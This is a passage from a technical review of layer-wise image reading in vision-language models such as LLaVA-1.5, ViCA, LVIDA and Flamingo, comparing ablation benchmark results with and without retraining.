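| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0, 1, 7–11, 14 (of 32) | 97.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 16 (of 40) | 97.0% |

The averages cover nine benchmarks. For the 7B model, the POPE score hardly changed, while GQA fell from 61.9 to 60.4 and TextVQA fell from 58.2 to 55.5. The language model's computation on the image fell to 4.1% of the original.

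The 7B version has eight reads, as many as Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, but all come in the first 15 of its 32 layers instead of spread over the whole network. ViCA therefore shows that a model can do well on these benchmarks without late reads if it is trained without them. But the 3B version, which has a different language model, kept reads up to layer 23, almost three quarters of the way up.

It is doubtful that layers 0 and 1 need to be on the list. A large change in the text vectors doesn't show that the change carries useful image information, and Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B needs an image token in its first layer mainly as an attention sink. Liu, Wu and colleagues didn't train a version without those two layers.

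ViCA did much worse on tasks that require locating objects. On three benchmarks that require drawing a box around a described object, it kept only 74.8% of the original score. In one test set, the share of boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the correct one fell from 63.1% to 40.9%. A looser measure, based only on the centre of the box, fell from 92.0% to 81.5%, so the model often found the right object but not its edges.

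Frozen image vectors alone could account for much of ViCA's problem with boxes, even without the missing reads. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with either the attention or the feed-forward step removed from the image update, but left all the reads in place. The average on similar location tasks fell from 54.0 to 37.2 without one step and to 50.6 without the other, though the paper's summary and detailed tables differ on which step caused the larger drop.

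### Reading at every layer, then at fewer

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Layer-wise Vision Injection with Disentangled Attention for Efficient LVLMs*, also keep the image vectors fixed but let the text attend to them at every layer. Their method, LVIDA, has separate key and value matrices for the image in each layer, as in Flamingo, but image and text still share one softmax.

LVIDA was trained alongside an ordinary token-concatenation version, using four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. At 7B, LVIDA reduced the language model's computation by 88%. It scored 62.4 on GQA and 61.4 on TextVQA, compared with 63.3 and 63.7 for the concatenation version, and did slightly better on POPE, with 87.4 compared with 86.6. As with ViCA, the model lost little performance overall without image updates.

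In a second experiment, which is more relevant to early absorption, they stopped the reads after a given layer. They used a version built on Llama 3.2 1B, a text-only model with 16 layers.

| Layers that can read the image | TextVQA | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 1200.9 | 28.4 |
| first 8 | 41.8 | 53.1 | 69.6 | 82.9 | 1185.8 | 22.5 |
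| first 2 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 65.8 | 81.8 | 1148.2 | 17.3 |
| first only | 39.5 | 50.3 | 62.2 | 80.2 | 1069.1 | 16.1 |

The first row here is the full LVIDA model. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead compare the cut-offs with the ordinary model, which scores 1334.6 on MME. Stopping halfway therefore appears to lose 149 points, but all but 15 of those are lost by switching to LVIDA.

This cut-off test uses a model whose image vectors never change, so it is closer than the LLaVA experiments to the test needed for Llama 3.2 Vision. If a model without the image would score 50 on POPE, a single read of the image at the first layer provides about 82% of the image's benefit, even though the queries in that layer depend on each word alone. That single read does much worse on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. Reading the image in six more layers after the second doesn't improve the TextVQA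 score at all, while reading it in the last eight layers adds almost nine points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model for each cut-off. If they did, the result is strong evidence that the model needs reads in its upper half, because training could have taught it to work without them. If they didn't, some of the loss could come from the disruption of removing reads the model was trained to use. Disruption is unlikely to explain all of the loss, because the losses were unequal and it would have to harm other benchmarks but not MME.

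Model size may help explain the contrast with ViCA, whose 7B model did well with no image reads after layer 14. When Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the image tokens halfway through their ordinary models, without retraining, the GQA score fell by 12.6 points in the 1B model and by 4.1 in the 7B model. The 1B model had only eight layers to process the image tokens before they were removed, while the 7B model had 16. This fits with the late reads that Liu, Wu and colleagues kept in their smallest model, though two small models are limited evidence.

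### Letting the image in late

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* also reports the opposite experiment, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B is retrained with image tokens that skip the first layers and enter the sequence at a later one. The layers before that point can neither read nor update the image tokens.

In the table, the general score is an average over GQA, MME, MMBench and MMStar. The text score covers three benchmarks that test reading text in images, and the location score covers the tasks that use bounding boxes.

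| Layers skipped | General | Text in images | Location | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

Skipping six layers lowers the general score by 0.7 points and raises the location score by two. Even with ten skipped layers, the losses are small. Benchmarks within the general average change in different directions. With six layers skipped, MME falls from 1507 to 1413, while MMBench rises from 64.1 to 66.2.

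The researchers explain this by the size of the image vectors, which are much longer than the text vectors when they enter the language model. What an early layer adds to such a long vector hardly changes its direction. When they shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more, and the model's image understanding got worse. They conclude that the projection prepares the image for the middle layers. ShortV suggests the same, since the layers where Yuan and colleagues could freeze the image without retraining included three of the first four.

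With enough training, LLaVA-1.5-7B does not do clearly worse without early reads of the image, so they aren't necessary on these benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a delay of six text layers would remove only the first of the eight reads, and a delay of ten would remove the first two. The LLaVA result gives some reason to expect that a retrained Llama 3.2 Vision could do without its earliest reads, but it would have far fewer reads left than LLaVA.

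When six layers are skipped, the text tokens can still attend to the image in the other 26, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention to the image in late layers is necessary.

The late-entry model does well without reading the image before layer 6, and ViCA does well without reading it after layer 14. These results don't show that reads between those layers are enough, because the two models have different weights. The late-entry model may have learned to rely on reads above layer 14, and ViCA on its reads at layers 0 and 1. Showing that the layers in between are enough would require training a model that can read the image only there.

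### What a model can learn and what it did before

Researchers can restrict a model to reading the image only in a set of layers $A$, using either its original weights $\theta$ or the weights $\theta_A$ obtained by training with that restriction. The score $S(A;\theta)$ shows how well the original model does with those reads, while $S(A;\theta_A)$ shows how well a model of this design can do with them. Liu, Wu and colleagues measured both scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and did the same for the image updates.

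| What the model can still do | Score kept without retraining | Score kept after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| read the image only in layers 0, 1, 7–11 and 14 | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| everything except attention updates to the image | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| everything except feed-forward updates to the image | 71.2% | 99.2% |

The two answers differ most in the last row. The original model uses its feed-forward updates to the image vectors, mostly in layers 5 to 11, since keeping only the updates in those layers preserved 96.8% of the score without retraining. The retrained result alone would wrongly suggest that LLaVA does nothing useful to its image vectors there.

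The first row is the most relevant to the early-layer claim. Without retraining, the model keeps 93.5% of its score when it reads the image only at the eight chosen layers, 63.0% when it reads only at the other 24, and 46.2% when all reads are blocked. Relative to that last baseline, the chosen layers provide about 88% of the image's benefit and the others about 31%, though the baseline may be too low because blocking every read also disturbs the text. The original model therefore takes in most of what it needs at those eight layers. Its GQA score drops from 61.9 to 54.4 when it can read only there. After retraining, the score is 62.7, so the new model either gets the missing information through the same eight layers or manages without it.

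There is direct evidence that, in the late-entry models, work the ordinary model does early happens in later layers. The researchers compared each image vector with word embeddings to see whether it resembled the name of the object it showed. In the ordinary model, the share of vectors that did so rose quickly and levelled off after about layer 7. When the image entered later, the share started at about the same level but rose over a wider range of layers.

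After retraining, a good score is weaker evidence about the original model, so LLaVA's small loss after skipping six layers doesn't show that the ordinary LLaVA ignores the image in those layers. A bad score is stronger evidence about the design, and Flamingo's large loss with a single read is harder to dismiss because that version was trained with only one read from the start and didn't have to adapt from another design.

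The studies are also less independent than they look. ViCA, the late-entry experiment and Fan and colleagues' earlier work on attention sinks come from overlapping teams at one institute in Ningbo, and all three rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5.

Flamingo's ablation has the same limitation as the other retrained models. It shows that six cross-attention blocks are nearly enough for a model trained with six. The standard Flamingo-3B was trained with 24, and all of its gates opened, so it may well use all 24 to do what the smaller version does with six. Testing this would require switching off 18 of its blocks without retraining, and Alayrac and colleagues report no such test.
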